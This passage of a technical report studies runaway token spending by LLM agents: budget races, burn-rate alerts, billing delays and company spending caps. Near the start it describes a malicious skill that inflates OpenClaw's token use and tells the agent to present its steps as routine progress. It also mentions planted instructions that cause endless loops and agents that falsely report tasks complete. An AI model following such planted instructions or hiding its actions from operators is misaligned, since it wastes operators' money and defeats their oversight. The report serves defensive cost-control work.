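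| Run | Input tokens | Output tokens | Context tokens | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest skill | 3,600 | 425 | 28,000 | Yes |
| Malicious skill, mild | 25,000 | 14,000 | 125,000 | Yes |
| Malicious skill, stronger | 25,000 | 14,000 | 190,000 | Yes |
| Malicious skill, strongest | 34,000 | 28,000 | 249,000 | No |

Dong and colleagues report six- to sevenfold amplification for the two attacks that returned the headline, though their own context figures give 4.5 for the mild version and 6.8 for the stronger one. They contrast this with factors of 65 to 658 in the simulation, but the difference is partly due to what was measured. Their factor covers the agent's whole context, which was already 28,000 tokens in the honest run, while the simulation's factors cover only output. Output in OpenClaw rose 33-fold in both successful attacks, which is about half the lowest factor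 in the simulation and much closer to it than their comparison suggests. The paper gives only one figure for each configuration, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

Some of the remaining difference arose because the researchers had chosen milder settings than the simulation's, but more of it came from the agent's behaviour. The skill required long stretches of mechanical text, and after making mistakes in two attempts, Gemini, without being told to, wrote a one-line program to produce the text instead of writing it out token by token. That cut the output for each such step from about a thousand tokens to about thirty.

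The same freedom made the strongest version more expensive. The agent failed to complete the procedure and declared the skill faulty. It then tried the standard skill, searched the web, shut down stuck processes and went back to the original service. This took more than 11 minutes, compared with less than two for the stronger attack that succeeded, and used about nine times as much context as the honest run. A measure that includes only attacks with a correct answer would count this run as a failed attack, although it cost the operator the most.

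How much of this the user could see depended on the interface. In a chat application such as Telegram or Discord, OpenClaw shows the full contents of every tool call, so an attentive user would notice pages of pointless text. Its terminal interface shows only the agent's summaries, and the malicious skill included instructions to describe the agent's steps as routine progress. When OpenClaw runs a skill on a schedule, it shows nothing. Scheduled runs can waste tokens even without an attacker. Dong and colleagues cite reports from OpenClaw users whose misconfigured automations consumed 5.7 million tokens overnight.

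## Sixty-three documented overruns in agent software

On the public issue trackers of agent software, other users have described overruns that no attacker caused. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 such reports, dating from 2023 to April 2026. It also lists 47 entries about missing budget controls: 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a control and 5 borderline cases. The 110 entries come from 21 projects. Most are frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain and AutoGen, and a few are finished agents, such as Claude Code.

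### How the catalogue came together

Khan selected agent projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars that offered a budget setting or had an issue about runaway costs. A search of their issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" produced 167 candidates. Khan kept 110 that described a loss, a specific mechanism or a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem.

This method shows that the same failures recur in software that different teams wrote. It can't measure how common overruns are, because it finds them where people have already complained. As a check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without first looking for cost problems and read 186 of their issues. Twelve of the projects had qualifying entries, 63 in all, which matches the main catalogue's total by coincidence. Only one person classified these, mostly from the title and first comment.

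Maintainers often fixed a bug within days, but Khan found no overrun that anyone had prevented before a user paid for it. The way the cases were found also weakens this observation. People rarely report overruns that were prevented, so the catalogue would contain few such cases even if precautions usually worked.

A second rater independently sorted the entries into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' acknowledgements and feature requests. The two raters chose the same label in 101 of 113 comparisons, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the mechanism behind each entry was only moderate, at 0.44. The count of 63 confirmed overruns is based on Khan's own sorting. The 0.837 figure does not quite apply to that count, because the raters' labels divide the entries differently (82 of the 110 count as bugs).

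### Where the money went

Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries. In one, a bug made Claude Code repeatedly run the step that shortens its history when the history grows too long. One user spent $235 in four days, about $59 a day. Anthropic fixed the bug two days after the report. A few of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded cost almost as much, so it would have been hard to set a spending alarm that caught this bug without also flagging a heavy week of work.

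Another 22 entries concern costs that the operator could not see. In one issue, which was closed without a fix, a user found that LangChain's counter reported 815 tokens for a request that a second count put at about 13,000. A run cap that relied on this counter would have allowed about sixteen times the intended spending.

Growing context accounts for 13 entries. In Mastra, another framework, a second model keeps track of what the agent has done. During runs with many tool calls, it received up to 2 million tokens in a single call, which would cost $8 at $4 per million tokens. Shortening the history is not always safe. A maintainer of the smolagents framework said the team had decided against cutting old steps because doing so "would introduce silent errors". Zhang and colleagues' agents mostly failed once their history was gone, which suggests the worry was reasonable.

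In 12 entries, the software had no working budget control. These include the largest loss in the catalogue, in which a user of Danswer, a program that answers questions from an organisation's documents, reported spending about €2,000 in a few days. Other projects had a control that stopped working after an update, or one that ignored the tokens in the prompt. Individual users reported these losses.

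The last main group has 11 entries and concerns sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts and gives part of its task. Khan associates this group with sub-agents that spend from one budget at the same time, but it also includes an OpenClaw session that had no cap, and so no shared limit for sub-agents to exceed. That session made 123 calls to Claude Opus in 16 minutes and cost $4.85. The maintainers declined to add a cap.

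The remaining 25 entries involve storage (13), settings that the software silently ignored (6), and images or other media (6). In one entry, a framework passed a picture to the model as text, and the picture took up 254,201 input tokens.

These groups overlap. One user asked how to turn off retries after a timeout because the software ignored the setting for it, so the case is both a retry loop and an ignored setting. The counts and the order of the groups are therefore only a rough guide to what goes wrong.

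### Loops that no limit covers

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 Python agent projects for endless loops rather than relying on users' reports of large bills. Their tool flagged 74 possible loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. The most common were unlimited retries (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14). Of the 68 loops, 65 could exhaust the budget for model calls.

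Most frameworks let developers limit the number of iterations, but the limit may not cover the part that repeats. Suppose a program checks an agent's answer and sends the agent back to work whenever the answer fails. A limit of ten turns ends each attempt, but the total is unbounded if nothing limits the number of attempts. A loop also has no fixed limit if its only exit depends on the model's output. Hou and colleagues found a loop in the Bisheng project that ends only when the model stops calling tools.

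They found another in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as an example for developers. If the language model returns an empty reply, the assistant adds a request for a proper answer to the history and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of retries. Each retry lengthens the history, so the next one costs slightly more.

Unlike Khan's catalogue, this study includes the total number of projects examined, and the confirmed loops affect 0.7% of them. That figure probably underestimates how many agents can run without end, because the scan finds only loops that are visible in the code and misses agents that make no progress inside a loop that looks sound. However, these overruns are potential, and nobody knows how many ever led to charges.

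A model can trigger the NVIDIA loop accidentally by returning an empty reply. Hou and colleagues also consider an attacker who has only an ordinary user's access and cannot change the code. This attacker can deliberately keep the same kind of loop running by submitting documents, links or support tickets that influence the model's output or cause errors.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. The agents fell into long, costly conversations and, in response to harmless requests, started background processes with no set end. The paper also cites earlier work in which planted instructions caused endless action loops in more than 80% of attempts. The provider bills for the calls whether or not someone planted instructions, and the operator can't tell from the total why the agent made them.

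In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper, Luo, Dai and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents with a tool called AgentDoS. They found 36 flaws, in 16 of the agents, that let a user exhaust the machine's memory or disk. They report that 15 of the flaws have received CVE identifiers, the standard public reference numbers for security flaws.

These flaws exhaust the resources of the operator's machine rather than the token budget, but they do so in a similar way. One agent stopped each download after 30 seconds, which allowed about 300 MB, but kept the files after the session ended. Many small downloads could then fill the disk, just as many permitted turns can exhaust a run's budget.

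Luo and colleagues observe that such requests resemble normal work, since people often ask an agent to download a file and summarise it. An attacker can also use up most of the space, so that an honest user's request exceeds the limit and the maintainer blames that user. A shared token budget has the same weakness, because the run that reaches the cap may have used very few of the tokens.

AutoGPT's developers set limits of 100 MB per file and 1 GB per run, and the software now deletes the files when the task ends. Tighter limits would stop some legitimate work, such as a literature review that needs many papers.

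### When several sub-agents check the same budget

A cap limits the loss whatever caused the spending, if it acts in time. Microsoft argues that a monthly budget cap cannot stop a runaway agent because it acts on a total known only after the run has finished. This is true of a cap that waits for the month's accounts, but a host or gateway that checks the total between calls can stop the run much sooner. The call that exceeds the cap may still be charged.

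Khan ran a retry loop under five existing controls with a cap of two cents, and all five let spending exceed the cap in all 30 trials. Three of them limited the number of steps rather than the money spent. With a smaller cap of about half a cent, step limits let spending reach nearly 14 times the cap on one provider's model. The other two controls counted money, but only after each call, so they allowed one call too many. One extra call is a large overrun on a two-cent cap, but an operator with a $10 cap would hardly notice it.

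The error grows when several sub-agents work at once. Khan tested this with three sub-agents that shared a cap of 60 units, each unit being a thousandth of a cent. Every call had an estimated maximum cost of 31 units and an actual cost of 23. The unprotected version went wrong like this:

1. The three sub-agents start, and the shared counter reads 0.
2. One sub-agent checks the budget. Its estimate of 31 fits under 60, so it calls the model and waits for the reply.
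3. The host will record the cost only when the reply arrives, so the counter still reads 0. The other two sub-agents make the same check and also call the model.
4. The replies arrive, each call adds 23 to the counter, and the total reaches 69.

Each check was correct when the sub-agent made it. If the sub-agents had taken turns, the last one would have found 46 units already spent, and its estimate of 31 would have exceeded the remaining budget. Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on whether one process records its change before another reads the old value. With a thousand sub-agents, nearly a thousand calls could get past the cap this way.

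### Reserving the cost before the call

To fix this, the host subtracts the call's maximum possible cost from the budget before sending it, then returns the unused amount when the reply arrives. The host must check the budget and subtract in one step that no other sub-agent can interrupt, which programmers do with a lock.

In the example, the first sub-agent reserves 31 of the 60 units and leaves 29. The others also need 31, so the host refuses them. When the reply arrives with a cost of 23, the host returns 8 units, and 37 are available again. Khan compared this approach with splitting the budget in advance, so that each sub-agent has its own share:

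| Version | Cap | Calls allowed | Total cost | Trials over the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with lock (Python) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with lock (Rust) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

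(The locked Rust version used a much shorter prompt, which cost only one unit.)

Khan set the model to give nearly identical replies each time, so the trials mostly repeat a single outcome, and the 30 out of 30 result does not estimate how often such races happen. In further tests, the unprotected version overspent whenever three calls cost more than the cap, and only then.

The zeros also leave out some refused work. Two calls at 23 units each would have fit under the cap of 60, but the locked Python version allowed only one and the split version allowed none. The split version gave each sub-agent 20 units, less than the estimate of 31 per call, so it stayed within budget only because it made no calls. A host could recover some of this work by letting refused sub-agents wait until the first call settles, when the 37 available units are enough to reserve another.

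A programmer can still forget the lock. Khan built a library in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. The compiler rejects a program that copies a budget or spends it again after handing it to a sub-agent, so the faulty version cannot run. But none of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust, and a correctly locked counter gave the same protection. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked just as well. Reserving first matters more than the language, and a gateway described later also builds on this method.

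### What the caution costs

A reply's length isn't known in advance, so the host has to reserve enough budget for the worst case. Khan's default method typically reserves four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so the excess was far larger on a minority of calls.

In a trial with Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, the host had 40 tasks and a five-cent cap. It ran 22, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. Running all 40 would have cost about 7.3 cents, so it had to refuse some. But about five of the refusals were wrongful cut-offs, because the unspent 0.96 cents would have covered that many more tasks at the average cost.

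Reserving more than a call costs affects a single agent mainly near the end of its budget, because the host returns the unused part after every call. The effect is larger when many agents share a budget and work at once. If the budget can pay for 100 calls and the host reserves five times the cost of each, only 20 can be in progress together. The host will refuse a twenty-first call even though the budget has more than enough money for it.

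Better estimates reduce the problem. Adjusting estimates based on earlier calls cut the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens before each call brought the reservation close to the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Over a forty-turn run, the delay adds up to about 38 to 70 seconds, which is acceptable for a long coding task but less so for a customer waiting for an answer.

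Hidden reasoning tokens are harder to reserve for. Khan puts them at 5 to 50 times the visible output and warns that the ordinary output limit may not cover them, so a call can cost more than the host reserved. Coverage depends on the provider. OpenAI's limit covers both reasoning and visible output, so a host can reserve the whole amount, although most replies will use far less. If a provider's output limit excludes reasoning, the operator needs a separate limit for it.

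Reservation also fails if the reported cost is too low. The host returns the difference between its estimate and the reported cost, so it returns too much. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported half the true usage, and 666 went over the cap even though the estimates were high enough. When the provider reported a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138% of the cap.

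Checking the count against the actual bill every three calls reduced the number of sessions over the cap to 593 and the average excess to 23%. An operator can make this correction only as often as the provider publishes billing data.

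## Burn-rate alerts and spending dashboards

A cap acts when the money is nearly gone. An operator can get an earlier warning by monitoring how fast the agents spend, using a method that engineers developed for errors in online services. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running reliable systems, describes the method.

### How the method works for errors

A service-level objective (SLO) is a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget, the share of requests that can fail before the service misses its target.

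An alert that fires whenever the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1% would wake engineers for trivial problems, because ten minutes at that rate use up only 0.02% of the monthly error budget. An engineer could get 144 such alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the target.

Google's alerts measure the burn rate, which is how fast a budget is being used divided by the rate that would use it up exactly at the end of its period. A 30-day budget lasts 30 days at a burn rate of 1, 15 days at 2, and 43 minutes at 1,000. With a 99.9% target, a burn rate of 1,000 means that every request fails.

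To set a threshold, an engineer decides how much of the budget may disappear before somebody should know, and over what stretch of time (the window) to measure it. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* gives the formula:

burn rate = share of budget consumed × budget period ÷ window

A 30-day period has 720 hours, so the shares and windows that Google recommends give these thresholds:

- 2% in 1 hour: 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4
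- 5% in 6 hours: 0.05 × 720 ÷ 6 = 6
- 10% in 72 hours: 0.10 × 720 ÷ 72 = 1

Google suggests calling an engineer at once for a burn rate of 14.4 or 6, and opening a ticket for the next working day for a burn rate of 1. These thresholds change with the budget period. For a 7-day budget, Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* lists a burn rate of 16.8 for using 10% of the budget in one hour and 5.6 for using 20% in six hours.

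A single threshold would miss burn rates just below it. If the only alert were a one-hour alert set at 36, a steady burn rate of 35 would never trigger it but would use up the whole 30-day budget in 20.5 hours. The longer windows catch slower overspending like this.

With a long window, an hourly average can stay high for most of an hour after the problem has ended. Google therefore adds a short window, a twelfth as long, and the alert fires only when the burn rate exceeds the threshold in both. The long window shows that the problem has already used a significant part of the budget, and the short one shows that it is still going on. The one-hour alert, for example, also checks the last five minutes, so it stops about five minutes after the errors do.

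### The same thresholds applied to money

Suppose an operator has $30,000 to spend on agents over 30 days. Spread evenly over 720 hours, that allows $41.67 an hour, and the alerts fire at these amounts:

| Burn-rate threshold | Long window | Spending in it | Short window | Spending in it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14.4 | 1 hour | $600 | 5 minutes | $50 |
| 6 | 6 hours | $1,500 | 30 minutes | $125 |
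| 1 | 72 hours | $3,000 | 6 hours | $250 |

These alerts work well against sudden, expensive abuse. The Register reported one such case, which nate retells in *API Cost Protection* for the software company Zuplo. A startup normally spent about $180 a month on Google's Gemini models until somebody stole its key and ran up $82,314 in 48 hours, or about $1,715 an hour. With live spending figures, the fast alert would have fired after 21 minutes on a $30,000 budget and after about eight seconds on a $180 budget.

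A single legitimate job can trigger the same alert. The thousand subordinate agents in the first section, each making a cached forty-turn run, cost about $750 for input alone. If they finish within an hour, the alert fires, even though nothing has gone wrong and the job has used only 2.5% of the monthly budget.

Google describes a similar problem in services with few users. If a service gets ten requests an hour and one fails, that failure uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget. This is a burn rate of 100 (the chapter prints 1,000, but a 10% failure rate is 100 times the permitted 0.1%), which would alert an engineer immediately. One of Google's remedies is to monitor several small services as a group, but then the complete failure of one may not count as significant. Pooling agent budgets involves the same tradeoff. On a shared budget of $300,000, the fast alert fires at $6,000 an hour,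 so neither the $750 job nor a $750 theft would trigger it.

A slow attack can avoid all three thresholds. Suppose a group of agents normally spends $21,000 a month, evenly around the clock, for a burn rate of 0.7. A malicious tool then adds 30% to the cost of every run. The burn rate rises to 0.91, no alert fires, and the operator loses $6,300 a month while the total bill of $27,300 stays within budget. The tool that Zhang, Wang and colleagues built to steal computation added 18.6% for one stolen task per run, which would raise the burn rate to 0.83 and cost this operator about $3,900 a month.

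If the same agents worked only on weekdays, the attack would raise their weekday burn rate from 0.98 to 1.27 and trigger the 72-hour alert. But 3% more legitimate work in a week without an attack would also trigger it.

A much simpler alert, an email at 80% of the budget ($24,000), works better against this attack. The email would arrive on day 27 of the attacked month, after a loss of about $5,500. It would never arrive in a normal month, because normal spending stops at 70% of the budget. An operator who normally used 85% would get the email every month and learn to ignore it.

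### Speed and waste

Burn-rate alerts work poorly for spending because an error budget counts only bad events. In *How to implement multi-window, multi-burn-rate alerts with Grafana Cloud* (Dedesko and Mariani, 2025), each alert divides failed requests by all requests. If a service gets twice as many customers but the same share of requests fails, its burn rate does not change.

A spending budget counts every call, useful or not, so twice as many customers means twice the burn rate. A burn rate of 1 means that money is being spent as planned, whereas in an error budget it means that the service is failing as often as its target permits.

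The equivalent ratio for money would be wasted spending divided by total spending, but no meter records waste, and burn rate measures only how fast money is spent.

The rate of spending alone is sometimes enough to reveal a wasteful loop. The Zuplo article also retells an SD Times report about an agent that kept resubmitting contracts to a review service at $1.58 each, until the bill reached $1.6 million over a weekend. The service's gateway approved every request, and the article quotes Derric Gilling as saying that a token rate limit "measures throughput, not waste". A burn-rate alert also measures throughput, but it would have caught this loop, which spent about $27,000 an hour if it ran for 60 hours. It would miss a loop that wasted $10 an hour, or $7,200 a month, if the company's total spending stayed below the alert's threshold.

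### What dashboards reveal

A dashboard divides total spending by labels such as key, model or team, so an operator can see where an increase came from. The level of detail depends on how calls reach the provider. Cloudflare (2026), which sells a gateway for AI calls, describes a common arrangement in which all of a company's engineers share one key. When the invoice arrives, nobody can tell whether the money went to a research team, an intern sorting email with an expensive model or an automated job that ran out of control over the weekend.

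Operators can break down the same spending by user, team and application if they use separate keys or a gateway that attaches a name to each call. The software company Smartsheet shows all employees its AI spending by department and manager, according to PYMNTS's *Companies Look to Cloud-Era Solutions to Control AI Spending* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Smartsheet also alerts employees who are about to reach their token limits. An employee who started a job is well placed to notice when it costs far more than it should.

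Dashboards also reveal sudden changes in spending. Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* describes a system that compares each project's spending with its history. For AI services, the system sends early alerts, expected 20 to 40 minutes after the usage, and lists the project and the three billing items that contributed most.

Security products also look for spikes. A detector described in Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* learns from 30 days of activity, then checks ten-minute periods for a sudden increase in requests to a model. The company rates the alert as low or medium severity, which seems right because a product launch could also trigger it.

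These tools are therefore good at finding runaway loops and stolen keys.

### What dashboards miss

Gradual increases in spending are much harder to detect. A system that sets its baseline from past spending will include the cost of an attack in that baseline if the attack starts gradually or was there from the beginning. A detector that counts requests also misses attacks that make each request more expensive without adding more requests. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, warns that requests per second no longer help customers estimate their bills.

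Average spending can hide a single expensive run. Zhu and colleagues recorded a mean cost of $1.01 for one request to a coding agent. At that price, the operator who spends $21,000 a month handles about 690 requests a day. If one of them costs $50, more than five times the 99th percentile, the day's average rises from $1.01 to $1.08, which nobody would notice on a chart of daily spending.

Dashboards built on billing data also rarely identify the tool behind a cost. Suppose a tool returns 20,000 tokens on turn 5 of a 40-turn run. Those tokens are included in the input of the 35 remaining calls, adding 700,000 input tokens, which cost $2.80 on Claude Opus 5.5 without caching. The bill lists all of them as model input. A root-cause panel may correctly show input tokens as the main contributor, but the operator still doesn't know which tool to remove.

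TechTarget's *How autonomous AI workloads reshape cloud cost management* explains that conventional infrastructure metrics do not show how an agent's many cheap steps add up either. McMullin and Gupta (2026) announced a Google Cloud agent that looks for what drives a customer's AI costs. To link a charge to a particular tool, this agent would probably also need records of what the customer's own agents did.

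No dashboard measures the value of the work. Google Cloud lets users mark an anomaly as an expected increase, for example during a migration, but doesn't offer this option for its early alerts for AI services. Making that judgement also requires someone who knows about the migration. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, says that security teams rarely look at billing dashboards and finance teams rarely look at how agents work. The person who sees the spike may therefore not know whether it was worth the money.

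### How old the figures are

Billing dashboards also omit calls that the provider has not billed yet, sometimes for hours. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs may pass a threshold before the notice arrives. It says it updates the underlying billing data at least once a day.

On Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, a budget alert can arrive as much as 49 hours after the spending that triggered it, even without unusual delays. According to Microsoft's *Create and manage budgets*, cost data typically appears within 8 to 24 hours, the system checks budgets against it every 24 hours, and an email normally follows within an hour. Azure updates its estimated charges six times a day, but according to Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data*, individual services report their usage at different intervals and some charges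 arrive late.

Actual costs on Google Cloud usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer, according to the company's *Manage spend cap budgets*. Its spend caps use estimated costs instead and, according to Nambi, take effect within minutes for AI services.

A job that spends $600 an hour, just enough to trigger the fast alert in the example, would spend the following before anyone heard about it:

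| System | Documented delay | Spent in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS budgets | 8–12 hours between updates | $4,800–$7,200 |
| Azure budgets | 8–49 hours | $4,800–$29,400 |
| Google Cloud, actual costs | About a day, sometimes more | $14,400 or more |
| Google Cloud, early AI alerts | 20–40 minutes | $200–$400 |
| Google Cloud, spend caps | Minutes | $50 per five minutes |

With the longest Azure delay, the job could use almost the entire monthly budget before the alert email arrived. The theft from the startup lasted 48 hours, so it could also have ended before such an email arrived.

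Independent dashboards can't be more current than the data they receive. Vantage, which combines bills from several providers, hides the latest two days by default so that customers don't mistake incomplete figures for final ones. Broadcom's *AWS cost data 48 hours behind* explains that in CloudHealth, a similar product, the most recent full day of AWS costs is two days old.

Burn-rate alerts can't work from a total that changes only every eight hours, because it doesn't show spending over the last five minutes or even the last hour. Cloud companies' budget alerts instead compare the total so far, or a forecast, with a fixed amount. An AWS alert on actual costs goes out only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold, so it gives no second warning if spending accelerates afterwards. AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to make a forecast, so a new project has none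 when its owners know least about its costs.

Automating the response removes only part of the delay. Google Cloud's *Set up programmatic notifications* describes messages that a program can act on. Google Cloud sends them several times a day, but they may arrive out of order, and it does not tell the customer if a faulty setup prevents delivery. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* provides a script that shuts off a whole project when it reaches its budget, but warns that spending may still exceed the budget, so customers with limited funds should set the budget below what they have.

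Spend caps are a considerable improvement. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that they became available to all customers in November 2026. But each cap covers only one service in one project, and only four services are eligible. Calls already in progress run to completion, and Google Cloud bills for whatever the customer spends before the cap takes effect. If someone manually lifts a cap, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount.

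The estimates can also be too high, because they use list prices and ignore discounts. A customer who pays 20% less than list price would be cut off after spending only $24,000 of a $30,000 budget.

Alerts also depend on someone reacting in time. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that warning emails are inadequate because a service can keep spending while its owner sleeps. At $600 an hour, a service would spend $4,800 in eight hours. Willison would make hard caps the default and expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. That is plausible for a hobby project, but a company whose customers depend on its agents may reasonably disagree, especially if the cap cannot distinguish a busy day from a broken loop.

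### Metering at the host

The provider reports the number of tokens with each reply, so the host can multiply that number by the token price and keep a running total of spending without waiting for the bill. The total is only seconds old, which is recent enough for an alert with a five-minute window.

A gateway can also track and limit spending for a whole company. Cloudflare's gateway calculates the cost of each request from the model's price and tracks the total in real time against daily, weekly or monthly limits. By default, it blocks further requests when spending reaches a limit.

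Snowflake's *Cortex AI Gateway* describes a gateway that records the user and cost of each request and labels model calls and tool calls separately. An identifier links each record to a log of the agent's steps, including their timing and any errors. An operator can start from an expensive call, find the run it belonged to and see which tool result came just before the cost went up. Logging must be turned on for any of this to work.

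Metering at the host has weaknesses that bills don't. A faulty counter can be badly wrong, as in the LangChain case, and the host's price list may be out of date.

More importantly, the host can meter only the calls that pass through it. Whoever stole the startup's key could have used it from any computer, and a meter in the startup's own software would have shown an ordinary $180 month. Only the provider could see those calls. Operators therefore need the provider's alerts to catch stolen keys and their own meter to catch misbehaving agents, and they can check the meter's accuracy against the invoice.

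### Measures that count the work

Faster figures still measure only speed. To detect waste, an operator has to relate spending to what the agents accomplished, and the simplest way is to calculate the cost per completed task:

cost per completed task = total spending ÷ number of tasks completed

Failed runs count in the total but not in the number of tasks, so the measure rises when agents fail more often as well as when they spend more. Suppose the agents in the example normally complete 20,000 tasks a month:

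| Month | Spending | Burn rate | Tasks completed | Cost per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | $21,000 | 0.70 | 20,000 | $1.05 |
| 30% more work | $27,300 | 0.91 | 26,000 | $1.05 |
| Attack adding 30% to each run | $27,300 | 0.91 | 20,000 | $1.37 |

A busy month and a month under attack can have the same burn rate, but the attack raises the cost per completed task. To see the difference, operators need to track the number of completed tasks as well as total spending.

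How soon an operator would notice an increase depends on how much costs vary by chance. The percentiles that Zhu and colleagues recorded for developers' requests roughly fit a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation about 2.9 times the mean. With 690 independent requests a day, chance would typically move the daily average by about 11% and the weekly average by about 4%. A 30% increase could be mistaken for chance on a single day, but it would stand out within a week or two. A theft of 18.6% would take somewhat longer to detect, and an operator with only a few dozen tasks a week might never be sure.

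Even a clear increase may have a harmless cause. Token use per commit at JetBrains was higher in weeks when a newly released model was in use, and shorter task descriptions raised Smékal's costs by about as much as the attack in the example. The measure also rises if people start giving agents harder work. An increase is therefore a reason to investigate but a poor basis for stopping agents automatically.

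The host has to verify that a task is complete before counting it in the average cost per completed task. Otherwise, an agent that gives up early and reports success will make the average look better. Even verified tasks can differ enormously in value, so a single average for bug fixes and week-long migrations has little meaning.

Growth per turn is available much sooner, while a run is still going. The host compares the length of each call's input with that of the previous call. In the running example, the history grows by 2,000 tokens a turn, compared with about 13,600 for Llama-3.3-70B under Zhou and colleagues' attack. The host can also identify the tool it called just before each jump, information that billing data lacks.

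An alert based only on how much text each turn adds can go off when an agent opens a long research paper for good reason. It can also miss the attack described by Yu and colleagues, in which repeated status checks add very little text per turn. A growth monitor therefore has to look for sustained growth or consider growth together with the number of turns. A later section describes an experiment that tested a growth monitor.

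An operator can also compare each run with earlier runs of the same type of task. This works very well for narrow tasks, such as Zhou and colleagues' one-tool questions, but much less reliably for coding. An alert at ten times the median cost would flag between 1% and 10% of the ordinary requests that Zhu and colleagues recorded.

Finer categories should help, because a request to rename a variable would no longer share a baseline with a request to rewrite a module. But each category then contains fewer runs, so its baseline takes longer to establish. The baseline may also already include the excess spending, if the hostile or faulty tool was in use when the operator started measuring. An operator who suspects this can compare runs that used the tool with runs of the same type that did not.

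## Spending limits at Cursor, Uber, Apple and other companies

In a few hours, a new developer at OX Security used up his team's monthly budget for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. After he received a notice that he had passed the limit, he opened his settings and found that he could raise the limit for the whole organisation to more than $1 million, although he wasn't an administrator. The administrator received no notice. OX Security's *Two Clicks to $1M* described the episode in December 2025.

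The company then showed how an attacker could exploit the flaw with two malicious links. One raised the team's spending limit, and the other started an endless series of model requests. Both worked with the permissions of the ordinary employee who clicked them. A cap therefore protects a budget only if those who spend from the budget can't change the cap. This applies to agents too, because an agent acting through an employee's account can often do whatever the employee can.

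### Who can raise the limit

Cursor already had a setting that restricted these controls to administrators, but it was off by default. OX Security notified Cursor on 3 December 2025 and had not received a reply when it published. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* contains no statement from Cursor either.

Cursor has since allowed only administrators to change a team's limit on its newer plan, The X Subscription, according to Cursor's *Spend limits*. On older Teams and Enterprise plans, any member can still raise the limit unless an administrator has turned on a restriction. In July 2026 that restriction also hid the spending page from non-administrators, as a Cursor employee explained in the forum thread *Missing on-demand usage figures*. Companies therefore couldn't restrict changes to the limit and also let all staff see what they spent.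 Members can now see the page even when the restriction is on.

OX Security found no such flaw at Anthropic, OpenAI or Windsurf, another coding tool, none of which let ordinary users change spending limits. According to OpenAI's *Setting usage limits for custom roles in ChatGPT Enterprise*, even ordinary administrators can't change limits, and only the workspace's owners can. Members can't see their limits, and the message they get when blocked gives no amounts. These rules make the cap hard to tamper with, but hiding it keeps employees from saving part of their allowance for an urgent task.

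OX Security made a similar complaint about Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. AWS replied that this was not a security issue, because customers decide who may change quotas and can set up budgets. That answers the charge that anyone can raise a limit, but not OX Security's other objection, that Bedrock has no spending cap until a customer sets one up.

### Balances that refill and accounts without limits

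A prepaid balance can also serve as a hard cap. OX Security praised OpenAI's version, in which requests stop when the balance reaches zero. Automatic refills remove that protection. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, discovered that a weekend coding session with Claude had cost him $1,000. His account refilled automatically in $1,000 steps, charging his card without requesting confirmation. Jenkins told the story to Fortune, and the Indian newspaper Mint repeated it.

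Jenkins's staff need approval to exceed their spending limits, but he has no limit. He blamed some of the cost on the agent's mistakes. With a monthly limit on refills, the balance would have capped spending again, but customers may have to set that limit themselves. OpenAI's *Managing credits and spend controls in ChatGPT Business* says that leaving the monthly limit blank allows unlimited purchases.

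A much larger loss is harder to verify. Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* attributes the story to Axios, which did not name the company, and says the company had failed to limit its employees' use of Claude. Mint repeated the figure without adding evidence in an overview of companies' AI bills. According to that overview, the 1% of clients of Ramp, a corporate card provider, that spent most on AI per employee averaged about $7,450 per person per month, while the median client spent $11. At the higher rate, a company would need about 67,000 employees to spend $500 million in a month, so the story is possible only for a very large company or one with heavy automated use.

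METR, a non-profit research organisation, has publicly disclosed that one of its researchers accidentally exposed a key in March 2026, and that attackers used about $600,000 worth of model access before anyone caught them. The Stack's *How a vibe-coded app let hackers use $600k worth of AI tokens* reports that METR had free access to the models, so no bill or spending ceiling drew attention to the theft. Its staff were also used to ignoring rate-limit errors because they had seen so many spurious ones.

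### What employers allow

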